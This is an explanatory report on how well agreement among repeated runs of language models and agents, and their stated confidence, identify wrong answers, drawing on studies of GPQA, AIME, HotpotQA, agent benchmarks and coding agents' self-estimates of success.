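The ranking of the scores may also differ on the operator's own model. The three models in the experiment are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and the comparison on GSM8K shows how much the usefulness of a vote can change between model generations. Two samples per question, each with a stated confidence, are enough to calculate all three scores and compare them on the same answers.

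## Repeated answers that agree and are wrong

A vote share can reveal an error only if the error changes from run to run. When a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the vote is unanimous and the answer gets the highest possible score. This seems to have happened with most of Qwen3's mistakes on GSM8K. Ding measured how common such errors are on much harder questions.

### Fifty samples per question, from 53 students

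The data came from a graduate computer science course, where 53 students ran the experiment using 198 four-option science questions from GPQA Diamond and 196 AIME problems. Each student compared two setups on the same questions: GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini, mini with and without chain-of-thought prompting, or mini and the full GPT-4.1. Each setup answered each question 50 times. An entry is one student's 50 answers to one question from one setup. There are 5,300 entries, or 265,000 answers in total.

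For each entry, Ding calculated the vote share, the fraction of samples that were correct, and whether the majority answer was correct.

The students wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody logged the exact model versions. Ding also chose the two comparisons to focus on after seeing earlier analyses, so the p-values for those comparisons are only descriptive.

Across the 12 combinations of setup and benchmark, the rank correlation between the vote share and a correct majority answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. These figures look worse than they are, because a yes-or-no label limits how high the correlation can go. If no vote shares are tied,

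rank correlation = (2 × ROC-AUC − 1) × √(3q(1 − q))

where q is the fraction of majority answers that are correct. Even a perfect ranking would get only 0.87 when half the answers are right, and 0.65 when 17% are, as with GPT-4.1 on AIME. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, calculated ROC-AUC from the same data. It ranged from 0.61 for GPT-4.1 on GPQA to 0.85 for mini on AIME.

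The GPQA results without chain-of-thought prompting show why the largest model had the least useful votes:

| Model | Majority answers correct | Entries with vote share of 0.8 or more | Wrong among those | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 0.20 |

On 77% of its entries, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. Mini was about as accurate, but its answers agreed less often. Accepting only answers with a vote share of 0.8 or more lowers the error rate from 48% to 36% with mini, but only from 52% to 48% with GPT-4.1. About 70% of GPT-4.1's wrong majority answers pass this threshold.

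A stricter threshold doesn't help much. About half of GPT-4.1's GPQA entries were unanimous, and only 59% of those were right.

To check whether the unlogged model versions explained the pattern, Ding reran 48 of the questions with dated versions of both models, one fixed prompt and 20 samples per question. GPT-4.1 reached a vote share of at least 0.8 on 81% of the questions and mini on 63%, but each model got 48% right. Calibration was again worse for GPT-4.1, though 48 questions are too few to establish that difference.

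### Why more votes don't remove a shared error

On any one question, a model has some probability of giving each possible answer. As the number of runs grows, the majority answer settles on the most probable one, whether or not it is right. Suppose a question has only two possible answers:

| Chance that one run is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 51 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 93% |
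| 40% | 32% | 7% |

Voting reduces random error, where a few runs give a wrong answer that the model usually avoids. It can't reduce shared error, where most runs give the same wrong answer, and adding votes makes that answer more likely to win. The vote share approaches 0.6 in both rows, so it can't be used to tell the two kinds of question apart.

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples per GPQA question from two small models. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for Qwen2.5 7B and 66% for Llama 3 8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because the gains on a minority of questions were large. When at least three-quarters of the samples agreed, the majority answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. The Llama figure is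 based on 35 questions, and the model's single-sample accuracy was barely better than guessing.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues tested whether one popular wrong answer per question is enough to produce majority votes for a wrong answer. They simulated independent votes in which wrong answers were as popular as they had been in other runs of the same question. For the GPT-4.1 models, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the average vote share behind wrong majorities on GPQA, and 59% to 78% on AIME. On multiple-choice questions, then, a single popular wrong option explains most of the agreement, but the simulation doesn't explain why the model chooses that option so often.

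### Recurring errors and the order of the options

If the wrong majorities were due to chance in sampling, they would rarely recur when another student ran the same question. Ding counted a result as confidently wrong if the vote share was at least 0.8 and no more than 30% of the samples were correct. With GPT-4.1, 28% of GPQA questions were confidently wrong for every student who ran them, and 50% were confidently wrong for at least one student. On average, only 2.5 students ran each question with a given setup, so "every student" often means one or two people. A few questions also seem ambiguous or seem to have the wrong answer marked as correct.

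Other errors depended on the prompt. Zhang, Tang and colleagues compared pairs of entries in which different students had asked mini the same GPQA question. Even when at least 98% of the samples in one entry agreed, the other entry's majority answer was different 17% of the time. Varying the wording between runs might therefore reveal some errors that repeated sampling from one prompt misses.

The order of the options also affects the majority answer. Ding gave 48 GPQA questions to mini and GPT-4.1 in the original order and in two random orders, with 50 samples each time. Mini's majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29% when the order changed, and GPT-4.1's fell from 46% to 39%. Mini chose the same option, by content, in all three orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 did so on 56%. Both models also chose D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. Some of the agreement between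 samples on GPQA therefore comes from a preference for certain letters. With only 48 questions, the sizes of these effects are uncertain, and they may differ between models. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found a letter preference across 24 models, but the result depended largely on one very small model, Llama 3.2 1B.

### Chain-of-thought prompting and other scores

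Chain-of-thought prompting raised mini's fraction of correct samples by about seven percentage points on both GPQA and AIME. Among GPQA entries with a vote share of at least 0.8, 28% were wrong with chain-of-thought and 39% without it. The evidence that it made the vote share a better guide to correctness is weaker. The rank correlation between vote share and a correct majority rose by 0.12 on GPQA, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.27, and by only 0.03 on AIME.

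Ding also compared vote share with stated confidence and P(True) on 50 GPQA questions, using mini. Average risk is the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all levels of coverage.

| Score | Questions with a score | Rank correlation | Average risk | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 50 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Stated confidence | 39 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| P(True) | 50 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
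| Average of ranks | 50 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.13 |

Vote share has the highest correlation. Stated confidence has the lowest average risk, but that average covers only the 39 questions with a readable confidence, which are a favourable subset. A fair comparison would recalculate the other scores on the same 39 questions. The correlations are not decisive either, because the intervals for stated confidence and P(True) both include zero. On AIME, the model gave a readable confidence on only 3 of 50 questions.

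The low ECE in the last row may be partly a coincidence, because ranks scaled from 0 to 1 average about 0.5, which is close to mini's accuracy on GPQA.

### Where the votes were useful

The correlation was positive for all 12 combinations and remained significant in each after correction for multiple tests. Votes were more informative where the average vote share was not close to 1. Mini's vote share averaged about 0.5 on AIME, and the correlation there was between 0.52 and 0.59. However, GPT-4.1's correlation on AIME was only 0.31, even though its vote share averaged 0.46. Its low accuracy explains part of this, but its ROC-AUC was also lower than mini's, at 0.74 compared with 0.85.

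Agreement also helped decide when to stop sampling. In a simulation on the stored answers, Ding stopped each vote once a consensus had formed, which used an average of 20 samples per question instead of 50 and left the error rate unchanged. Stopping early makes little difference to accuracy even when the consensus is wrong, because the remaining samples would rarely have changed it.

Using agreement to choose a model worked less well. Ding simulated a system that sent questions with low agreement to a larger model, GPT-4.1. At best, the system answered 36% of the GPQA questions correctly, while using mini for every question got 40%. GPT-4.1's repeated answers agreed more often than mini's but were no more accurate.

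### Newer models

The GPT-4.1 models date from April 2025, and Ding did not study models trained to reason at length. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning switched on and off, using eight samples per question on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, reasoning raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same question matched. For the 32-billion-parameter model, that chance rose from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA and from 0.30 to 0.49 on a set of maths problems.

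But reasoning also made errors less common, cutting the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right from 37% to 14%. Agreement still separated right answers from wrong ones well with reasoning on, with a ROC-AUC of 0.92 to 0.94 on the maths set and 0.81 to 0.83 on the other benchmarks, though it did slightly better with reasoning off. Althoubi also tried weighting the votes by other confidence signals, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and dataset was significantly more accurate than a plain vote.

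In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 further samples. As models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but the number of fully repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly. Scores based on agreement can't detect these repeated errors, almost by definition. P(True) did somewhat better. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, its ROC-AUC was 0.63 on repeated errors and 0.76 on other errors.

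Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested more capable models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on finance questions. They measured agreement across altered versions of each question, such as versions with paraphrases, reordered options or irrelevant text, so their results aren't directly comparable with vote shares from repeated runs. The models were wrong 8.7% of the time. Accepting only answers with a consistency of at least 0.8 kept 90% of them and lowered the error rate to 5.8%. The rejected answers were wrong 34% of the time, so low agreement was a useful warning. But 60% of all errors were among the accepted answers, and requiring perfect consistency removed very few of these errors.

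*MortarBench* (2026), a test of agents that process mortgage applications, gave models two versions of the documents behind each question. GPT-5.5 was 6.8 times as likely to get the second version wrong if it had got the first wrong, and the other models were between 3 and 10.7 times as likely. *MortarBench* attributes most errors to stable false beliefs, but the ratios would also be above 1 if some questions were harder than others, even if a model's wrong answers to the two versions differed.

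### Agreement between different models

An operator could instead compare answers from different models, hoping that they make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two models are both wrong:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and r is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model gets 20% of a set of yes-or-no questions wrong:

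| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Error rate when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 5.9% |
| 0.26 | 8.2% | 10.7% |
| 0.36 | 9.8% | 12.3% |

Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.36 for open models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, using classifiers that read the models' internal activations. In the example, choosing a second model from another family lowers the error rate among agreed answers by less than two percentage points. Halving both models' error rates would help much more, cutting the share of questions both get wrong from 9.8% to 4.2% at a correlation of 0.36.

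On multiple-choice questions, models from different providers often choose the same wrong option. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same option in 10 of 15 cases for Haiku 4.5, 10 of 14 for Sonnet 4.6 and 6 of 12 for Opus 4.7. Given how often each model chose each letter, they would agree by chance in 27% to 38% of cases, and only the Opus result was statistically compatible with that. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such agreement is higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models.

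Adding more models doesn't necessarily prevent agreement on wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) estimated that when nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, they gave only about as much information as two independent judges.

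A vote also can't choose an answer that no model gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested were wrong on 5.2% of a set of maths problems, so no method of choosing among their answers could exceed 94.8% accuracy. On GPQA questions without listed options, the share that every model got wrong was 12.7%.

The evidence for comparing models is stronger when answers are free text. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the errors that Qwen2.5 14B made on every sample. This figure isn't directly comparable with Ding's, which count only questions that both models got wrong. Free-text questions also allow far more wrong answers than multiple-choice questions with three incorrect options.

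Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested a score based on this difference. They took two samples from each of five small models instead of ten from one, and measured how closely the first model's answers matched the whole group's in meaning. Across ten tasks, the score separated right answers from wrong ones better than agreement among one model's own samples did. The gain came mainly from answers that one model kept repeating but the others contradicted. It was largest on tasks with a single correct answer, such as factual questions.

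## Tool-using agents run ten times on the same task

Two runs on a multiple-choice question agree if they choose the same option. Two runs of an agent can reach the same result by different steps, or different results by almost the same steps, so researchers have to decide what to compare. Two 2026 studies compared different things and reached different conclusions. In February, Mehta found that agreement between runs was much better than stated confidence at detecting an agent's failures. In October, a study of newer models on other tasks found that stated confidence outperformed six existing measures of agreement on average, though a new seventh measure did better still.

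### What counts as agreement

Suppose the search agent from the bridge example runs twice, and the first search in run 2 finds nothing:

| Step | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | search("Elm Bridge") | search("Elm Bridge opening year") |
| 2 | open("Elm Bridge") | search("Elm Bridge") |
| 3 | finish(1931) | open("Elm Bridge") |
| 4 | | finish(1931) |

The two runs give the same final answer, but run 2 includes an extra search, so they count as two distinct action sequences. Discrete semantic entropy, a related measure, computes entropy over groups of identical sequences.

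Other measures give partial credit:

- Tool-sequence similarity finds the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one list of tool names into the other, divides by the length of the longer list and subtracts the result from 1. Here it is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.
- Argument consistency lines the runs up by step number and measures how many of the arguments match. Here it is 0, because the extra search puts run 2 one step behind for the rest of the run.
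- Action-set consistency divides the number of tools that both runs used by the number that either used. Here it is 3 ÷ 3 = 1.
- Action-distribution consistency compares how often each run used each tool. Here it is 0.98.

The first two come from *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* and the last two from Bouchard and Chauhan. With more than two runs, each is an average over pairs of runs.

A different approach compares actions only when both runs are in the same state. Run 2's failed search adds no information, so its second search can be compared with run 1's first. The two runs then match at every shared state, and only the wasted step keeps the score below 1. The last column of the next table covers the case where run 2 ends with 1937 instead.

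| Measure | Both answer 1931 | Run 2 answers 1937 |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 1 | 0 |
| Whole action sequence | 0 | 0 |
| Tool-sequence similarity | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Argument consistency | 0 | 0 |
| Action-set consistency | 1 | 1 |
| Action-distribution consistency | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Agreement at shared states | 0.86 | 0.57 |

At least one of the two runs must be wrong if their answers differ, yet the measures based on tool names don't change.

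In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, six models ran ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting. Tool-sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency averaged 0.69. Runs were correct 90% of the time when tool-sequence similarity was above the median and 61% when it was below. Argument consistency was not significantly related to correctness, perhaps because many differences, such as searching for "Alice" or "alice", did not affect the result.

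### Results in free text or code

The closing messages in those runs matched word for word less than 5% of the time, even when the agent had made the same tool calls. Two correct code patches (sets of edits to a program's files) for the same bug may also use different variable names or change different functions. Ten runs can therefore produce ten different patches, each with a vote share of 0.1, even if all ten fix the bug.

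Voting requires a rule for when two outputs count as the same. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) describes several methods used by systems that repair real software bugs. TRAE treats patches as equal if they have the same syntax tree, a representation of code that ignores spacing. SIMA selects the patch closest in meaning to the rest, based on numerical representations of the text, without grouping them. *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (2026) links patches that overlap in both the files they touch and the names they edit, then treats each set of linked patches as a group.

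Unlike exact matching, a similarity rule may match patch A to B and B to C, but not A to C. The vote share then depends on whether the rule counts the three as one group or two.

The rule for which outputs count as equal matters even for a single tool call. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) sampled ten calls per request from eight models. Scores based on the spread of the samples improved when calls with the same syntax tree counted as equal, rather than only identical strings. When only identical strings counted as equal, the samples' semantic entropy had an average ROC-AUC of 0.72 over four kinds of request combined, compared with 0.76 for the token probabilities of one output.

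Bouchard and Chauhan used another LLM to read pairs of complete customer-service conversations and judge whether both reached the same outcome. They checked its judgements against the final state of the database on retail and airline tasks. When it called two runs equivalent, it was right 88% of the time, and it identified 93% of the truly equivalent pairs.

Agreement between runs can reveal failures because a task usually has one successful outcome but many ways to fail. In their data, the judge found the same outcome in 95% of pairs in which both runs succeeded, 22% of pairs with one success and one failure, and 40% of pairs in which both failed. But when an agent fails almost every time, nearly all the comparisons are between failures. GPT-4o mini succeeded on only 11% of telecom tasks, and its judged agreement there had a ROC-AUC of 0.34, worse than guessing.

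### Voting and filtering on 200 questions

Mehta's tasks had short answers, which avoided most of these problems. They came from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two Wikipedia articles. The agent could search ten paragraphs (two of them relevant), retrieve a text and submit an answer. Four models each attempted 200 questions ten times, for 8,000 runs.

Mehta then compared two ways of using three runs per question. Voting returns the majority answer to every question, while filtering returns an answer only if all three runs agree.

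| Model | One run correct | Vote of three correct | Correct when all three agree | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting added between 0.1 and 2.0 percentage points to accuracy. Even with ten runs, the largest gain was 4.4 points, for Llama, and Gemini lost 0.4 points. Filtering raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but it did so by leaving 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered.

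Based on the table, a vote of three would have correctly answered about 73% of the questions that the filter rejected for Claude, 70% for GPT-5 and 62% for Llama. Filtering therefore suits an operator who can pass the rejected questions to a person or a better system. If leaving a question unanswered is as bad as answering it wrongly, voting is better.

Sethi gives a formula that separates the two uses:

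change in accuracy = share of tasks corrected − share of tasks made wrong

Filtering changes no answers, so both shares are zero, while voting can raise either. In one of Sethi's experiments with a small model, agreement across reworded prompts had a ROC-AUC of 0.990. The system that used this score to decide when to resample got results identical to those of a single run but made 4.32 times as many calls.

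Mehta attributes the small gains from voting to wrong early steps, such as a search for the wrong person, which determine everything that follows. Some of the data fit this. Of Claude's errors, 61% were on questions where its ten runs followed at most two different action sequences, compared with 25% for Llama, which gained most from voting. But agreement between runs at the second step was at best slightly better than chance at predicting a correct majority answer (ROC-AUC 0.49 to 0.60). Mehta also didn't test the explanation by changing early steps, so it remains a conjecture.

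Gemini is the exception to the results on filtering. Its unanimous answers were right 73.4% of the time, and its other answers about 70%. Mehta attributes this small gap to Gemini making many consistent errors relative to lucky successes among its inconsistent runs, but the study's counts don't support that. Gemini was consistently wrong on 9% of questions and inconsistent but right on 14%, while GPT-5 was consistently wrong on 9% and inconsistent but right on 7.5%.

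Gemini's actions predicted its correctness much better than its final answers did. It was right 86.5% of the time on questions where its ten runs followed at most two different action sequences, but only 41.2% of the time where they followed four or more. This gap was the largest of any model.

Agreement is related to correctness partly because hard questions tend to produce both varied runs and wrong answers. Among the easiest two-thirds of questions, the gap between consistent and inconsistent tasks shrank to 16.5 points for Gemini, 11.2 for Llama and 6.8 for GPT-5, and disappeared for Claude. Agreement is still just as useful for filtering a mixture of easy and hard questions, but it may help less when an agent's tasks are all about equally hard.

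The correctness labels also contain errors. An answer counted as right if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it. Requiring an exact match would have cut Claude's accuracy from 81.5% to 43.6%. About 30% of the consistent errors on hard questions were correct answers written differently, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul".

### What three runs can establish

Mehta's bound on the gap between the observed and true frequency of an answer comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of independent observations:

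largest likely difference = √(ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2k))

Here k is the number of runs and δ is the accepted chance of a larger difference. With δ = 0.05 and three runs, the bound is √(3.69 ÷ 6) = 0.78. If two of three runs agree, the true frequency could still be anywhere from 0 to 1. If all three agree, the bound only excludes frequencies below 0.22. Reducing the bound to 0.10 would take 185 runs.

The inequality is loose because it has to hold for every possible distribution. For unanimous votes, the exact probability is easy to calculate. If the agent gives an answer with probability p, all three runs give it with probability p³, which is 5% when p is 0.37. Three matching runs are therefore reasonable evidence that p is above 0.37, and ten matching runs that it is above 0.74. An answer the agent gives only half the time still appears in all three runs one time in eight.

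The proof also has a gap, because it applies to an answer chosen in advance, while the vote share is that of whichever answer gets the most votes. The vote share therefore overestimates that answer's true frequency on average. If an agent picks between two answers with equal probability, each has a true frequency of 0.5, but the winning answer's vote share over three runs averages 0.75.

The weak bound is consistent with the filtering results because it applies to a single question, while the accuracy of unanimous answers is an average over more than 100. Poor estimates for individual questions can still separate a fairly good group of answers from a worse one.

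### Agreement against stated confidence

For the direct comparison, Mehta used three of the models and 100 of the questions, with five runs per question. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each run. The task was to predict whether the majority answer was wrong.

| Model | Agreement | Stated confidence | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.651 | 0.522 | 0.646 |
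| GPT-5 | 0.734 | 0.547 | 0.727 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.739 | 0.481 | 0.701 |

These ROC-AUCs are based on few errors, only 17 to 23 per model if the majority answers were wrong about as often as in the full set. Hanley and McNeil's formula then gives standard errors of 0.05 to 0.08. Llama's difference of 0.26 is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but Claude's 0.13 could be.

The choice of measure may also have slightly favoured agreement over stated confidence. On the full 200 questions, Mehta reports the best of several agreement measures for each model: the spread of final answers for three models and the number of action sequences for Gemini. If the comparison with stated confidence also used each model's best agreement measure, it gave agreement an advantage, because stated confidence had only one measure.

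Combining stated confidence with agreement did slightly worse than using agreement alone. Mehta concludes that agreement already contains whatever information stated confidence has, but the data support the simpler explanation that stated confidence probably had almost nothing to add, since it was close to chance and its correlation with agreement was low. The combination was also a logistic regression fitted to about 20 errors, which may explain the slight drop. In question answering with reasoning models, where stated confidence was informative, Del and colleagues found that an equal-weight average beat both scores.

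### Comparing actions from the same state

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphACM*, developed the measure based on shared states. The method works as follows:

1. Run the agent k times from the same starting point.
2. Describe each moment of each run as a state, made up of the current situation and what the agent has learned or done so far. In an online shop, for example, this is the current page and selected options, plus the product pages already opened.
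3. Merge identical states from different runs into one node of a graph, with the agent's actions as arrows between nodes.
4. At each node, find the fraction of pairs of runs that took the same action, including its arguments. If a run visited the node more than once, use its last action there.
5. Add up the results, giving more weight to nodes that more runs visited, and divide by the total number of actions.

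The formula for step 4 is

node agreement = pairs of runs with the same action ÷ (n × (n − 1) ÷ 2)

where n is the number of runs that took an action from the node. A node that only one run visited scores 0. The score for the whole task is then

task agreement = sum over nodes of (n × node agreement) ÷ total actions in all runs

In one household task, the agent had to put a salt shaker on a cabinet. At the start, five of the ten runs looked around and five went straight to a countertop. Each group of five contains 10 matching pairs, so 20 of the 45 pairs of runs match and the node's agreement is 0.44. The runs all later reached a second countertop and took identical actions from there, so every remaining node scored 1. The graph shows that the runs differed only in how they looked for the salt shaker, which a count of distinct sequences would not show.

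Node agreement estimates the chance that two new runs would choose the same action from that state. If the agent chooses actions with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, this chance is p₁² + p₂² + …. For example, if the agent chooses one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the chance is 0.82.

The method depends on how the designer defines a state. If the definition leaves out something that affects the agent's choice, the graph will merge different situations and show false disagreement. If it includes irrelevant details, few runs will share a state and the score will be low even when the runs behave alike. Ma, Zhang and colleagues wrote separate rules for each environment.

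### Results in three environments

GPT-5.4 mini, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B each attempted 134 household tasks (ALFWorld), 168 tasks that involve calling apps through code (AppWorld) and 200 shopping requests (WebShop), with ten runs per task. A task counted as successful if at least half of its runs succeeded. For stated confidence, the agent gave a yes-or-no judgement of whether each run had succeeded, along with a probability. The paper doesn't specify how the ten judgements were combined.

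The table gives ROC-AUCs averaged over the three models:

| Score | ALFWorld | AppWorld | WebShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct sequences | 0.754 | 0.504 | 0.637 | 0.632 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.754 | 0.504 | 0.637 | 0.632 |
| Action-distribution consistency | 0.598 | 0.758 | 0.605 | 0.654 |
| Tool-sequence similarity | 0.657 | 0.817 | 0.548 | 0.674 |
| Action-set consistency | 0.727 | 0.812 | 0.500 | 0.680 |
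| Argument consistency | 0.745 | 0.804 | 0.637 | 0.729 |
| Stated confidence | 0.857 | 0.797 | 0.653 | 0.769 |
| Agreement at shared states | 0.930 | 0.831 | 0.673 | 0.811 |

Stated confidence beat all six earlier measures on average, but three of them did slightly better on AppWorld. Their overall averages were lower because of their results in the other two environments, and some of those results reflect a poor match between measure and task. Action-set consistency scored exactly 0.500 on WebShop for all three models, and the score did not vary when Ma, Zhang and colleagues resampled the tasks. It must have given every task the same score, presumably because every run used the same few types of action. Counting distinct sequences probably failed on AppWorld because almost every run there was unique.

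The type of task may also explain why argument consistency was the best of the earlier measures here but was not significantly related to correctness in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*. On ALFWorld, the command "go to" made up 41% to 60% of all steps, so most of the information was in the destination. On AppWorld, the models called 173 to 227 different functions, and the function names alone were informative. When Ma, Zhang and colleagues ignored arguments in their own method, its ROC-AUC fell on ALFWorld but rose slightly on AppWorld.

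Agreement at shared states outperformed stated confidence in eight of the nine combinations of model and environment. It scored 0.042 higher on average, though the 95% intervals for the two averages overlap slightly (0.79 to 0.84 for agreement and 0.74 to 0.80 for stated confidence). Measuring agreement also required ten runs of each task and rules for recognising states.

Run length may account for part of the lead. Long runs that keep returning to the same states score low, because the score divides by the total number of actions and each return adds to this total without adding to the agreement. On ALFWorld, failed tasks averaged 46 to 48 steps, close to the limit of 50, while successful ones averaged 15 to 23. A simple count of steps might therefore have predicted failure very well there, but the paper doesn't compare the score with one. Bouchard and Chauhan tested the number of turns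 as a predictor in customer-service tasks, where its ROC-AUC ranged from 0.40 to 0.83 depending on the model and subject.

Another of their experiments suggests that local agreement is a weak signal on its own. They replayed GPT-4o mini's airline conversations, stopped at each of 647 decisions and sampled the next action five times without carrying it out. The best score from these samples had a ROC-AUC of 0.588. The test covered only 50 tasks, 12 of them successful, which is too few to measure how much is lost by not letting the runs continue.

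### Why the studies disagree

The two studies' results differ mainly on stated confidence, which had ROC-AUCs of 0.48 to 0.55 in Mehta's comparison and averaged 0.77 in the later one. Agreement had ROC-AUCs of 0.65 to 0.74 in Mehta's comparison, similar to the averages of 0.63 to 0.73 for the six earlier measures in the later one. The studies share no models or tasks, so their results can't show which difference was responsible.

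The best evidence that the task matters comes from Bouchard and Chauhan, who used the same five models, prompt and kind of label for every set of tasks. On a set of function-calling tasks, stated confidence had a ROC-AUC of at least 0.75 for three of the models. On airline tasks it ranged from 0.40 to 0.70, and agreement between actions scored higher for all five models, though the difference was statistically clear only for Qwen3.5-9B. Over all four sets of tasks, the best self-assessment score for each model and set averaged 0.691, and the best agreement score averaged 0.705. The two are roughly tied, because the best agreement score was chosen from four options and the best self-assessment score from only two.

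One possible reason is that some failures are easy to see in the record of a run. If an ALFWorld agent has spent 50 steps without finding the salt shaker, a model that reads the record can detect that the task isn't done. A wrong answer to a HotpotQA question looks much like a right one, and a WebShop run can end in a purchase whether or not the product is right. The results fit this explanation, since stated confidence was most useful on ALFWorld, weaker on WebShop and close to chance on HotpotQA. Nobody has tested it directly, but a first test would be to exclude runs that reached the step limit.

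Newer models are a less convincing explanation. The average ROC-AUC of stated confidence varied less between the newer models, from 0.75 to 0.80, than between the three environments, from 0.65 to 0.86. Stated confidence can also separate a weak model's successes from its failures well on some tasks. In Bouchard and Chauhan's tests, gpt-oss-20b succeeded on only 5% of the function-calling tasks, but its stated confidence had a ROC-AUC of 0.83 (interval 0.75 to 0.91).

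The studies also asked for confidence in different ways. Mehta asked for a rating from 0 to 100, while the other two asked for a yes-or-no judgement with a probability. A "no" at 90% becomes a confidence of 0.10, so the yes-or-no format may make it easier for a model to give a low score. Bouchard and Chauhan's prompt also listed reasons to count a run as a failure, such as partial completion or wrong arguments. None of the studies tried both formats on the same runs, so the size of any effect from the format is unknown.

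The number of stated scores is unlikely to matter much. Mehta collected five per question, and Ma, Zhang and colleagues collected ten per task. If both studies averaged their scores, using ten should give a small advantage. In question answering, Del and colleagues found that going from five scores to eight raised ROC-AUC by less than 0.02.

The labels differ when the right answer wins the vote with less than half of the runs. If four of ten runs give the right answer and the other six each give a different wrong one, the most common answer is correct, but the task fails the rule that at least half of the runs must succeed. Based on Mehta's figures for five runs, the most common answer was right with fewer than three votes on about 10% of questions for Llama, 12% for Claude and 17% for GPT-5. Counting these as failures would make vote share look better as a confidence score, because these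 questions already have low vote shares. The change of label therefore can't easily explain why agreement lost its lead, though it could make stated confidence look either better or worse.

Researchers could test some of these explanations without rerunning any agents. They could isolate the effect of the prompt by asking for both kinds of confidence on the stored records, and they could calculate both labels from the same HotpotQA runs. Separating the effect of the model from that of the task would require new runs in which each study's models attempt the other's tasks.

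## Coding agents that estimate their own chance of success

Voting is hard to use with coding agents because each run takes a lot of compute and two correct patches can look quite different. Asking the agent to estimate its chance of success takes much less compute. In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues tested such estimates and found that they were far too high on average and barely separated patches that worked from patches that didn't.

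### One hundred hard tasks

GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the same 100 tasks, randomly sampled from SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software problems that need changes to an average of 107 lines in about four files. Automatic tests showed which patches worked.

A second agent, built on the same model, then estimated the chance of success before, during or after the work. In one version of the final review, it had to look for bugs before giving its estimate. It had read-only access, so it could search the code and the version history but couldn't see test results. When it reviewed a finished patch, it didn't see the run that had produced it.

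| Model (success rate) | Estimate | Average | ROC-AUC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before | 70% | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| | After | 73% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 61% | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| | After | 77% | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 62% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
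| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before | 64% | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| | After | 61% | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 47% | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Every Brier score in the table is above 0.25, the score from giving every task a 50% chance of success. Lower scores are better, so by this measure every set of raw estimates did worse than that constant guess.

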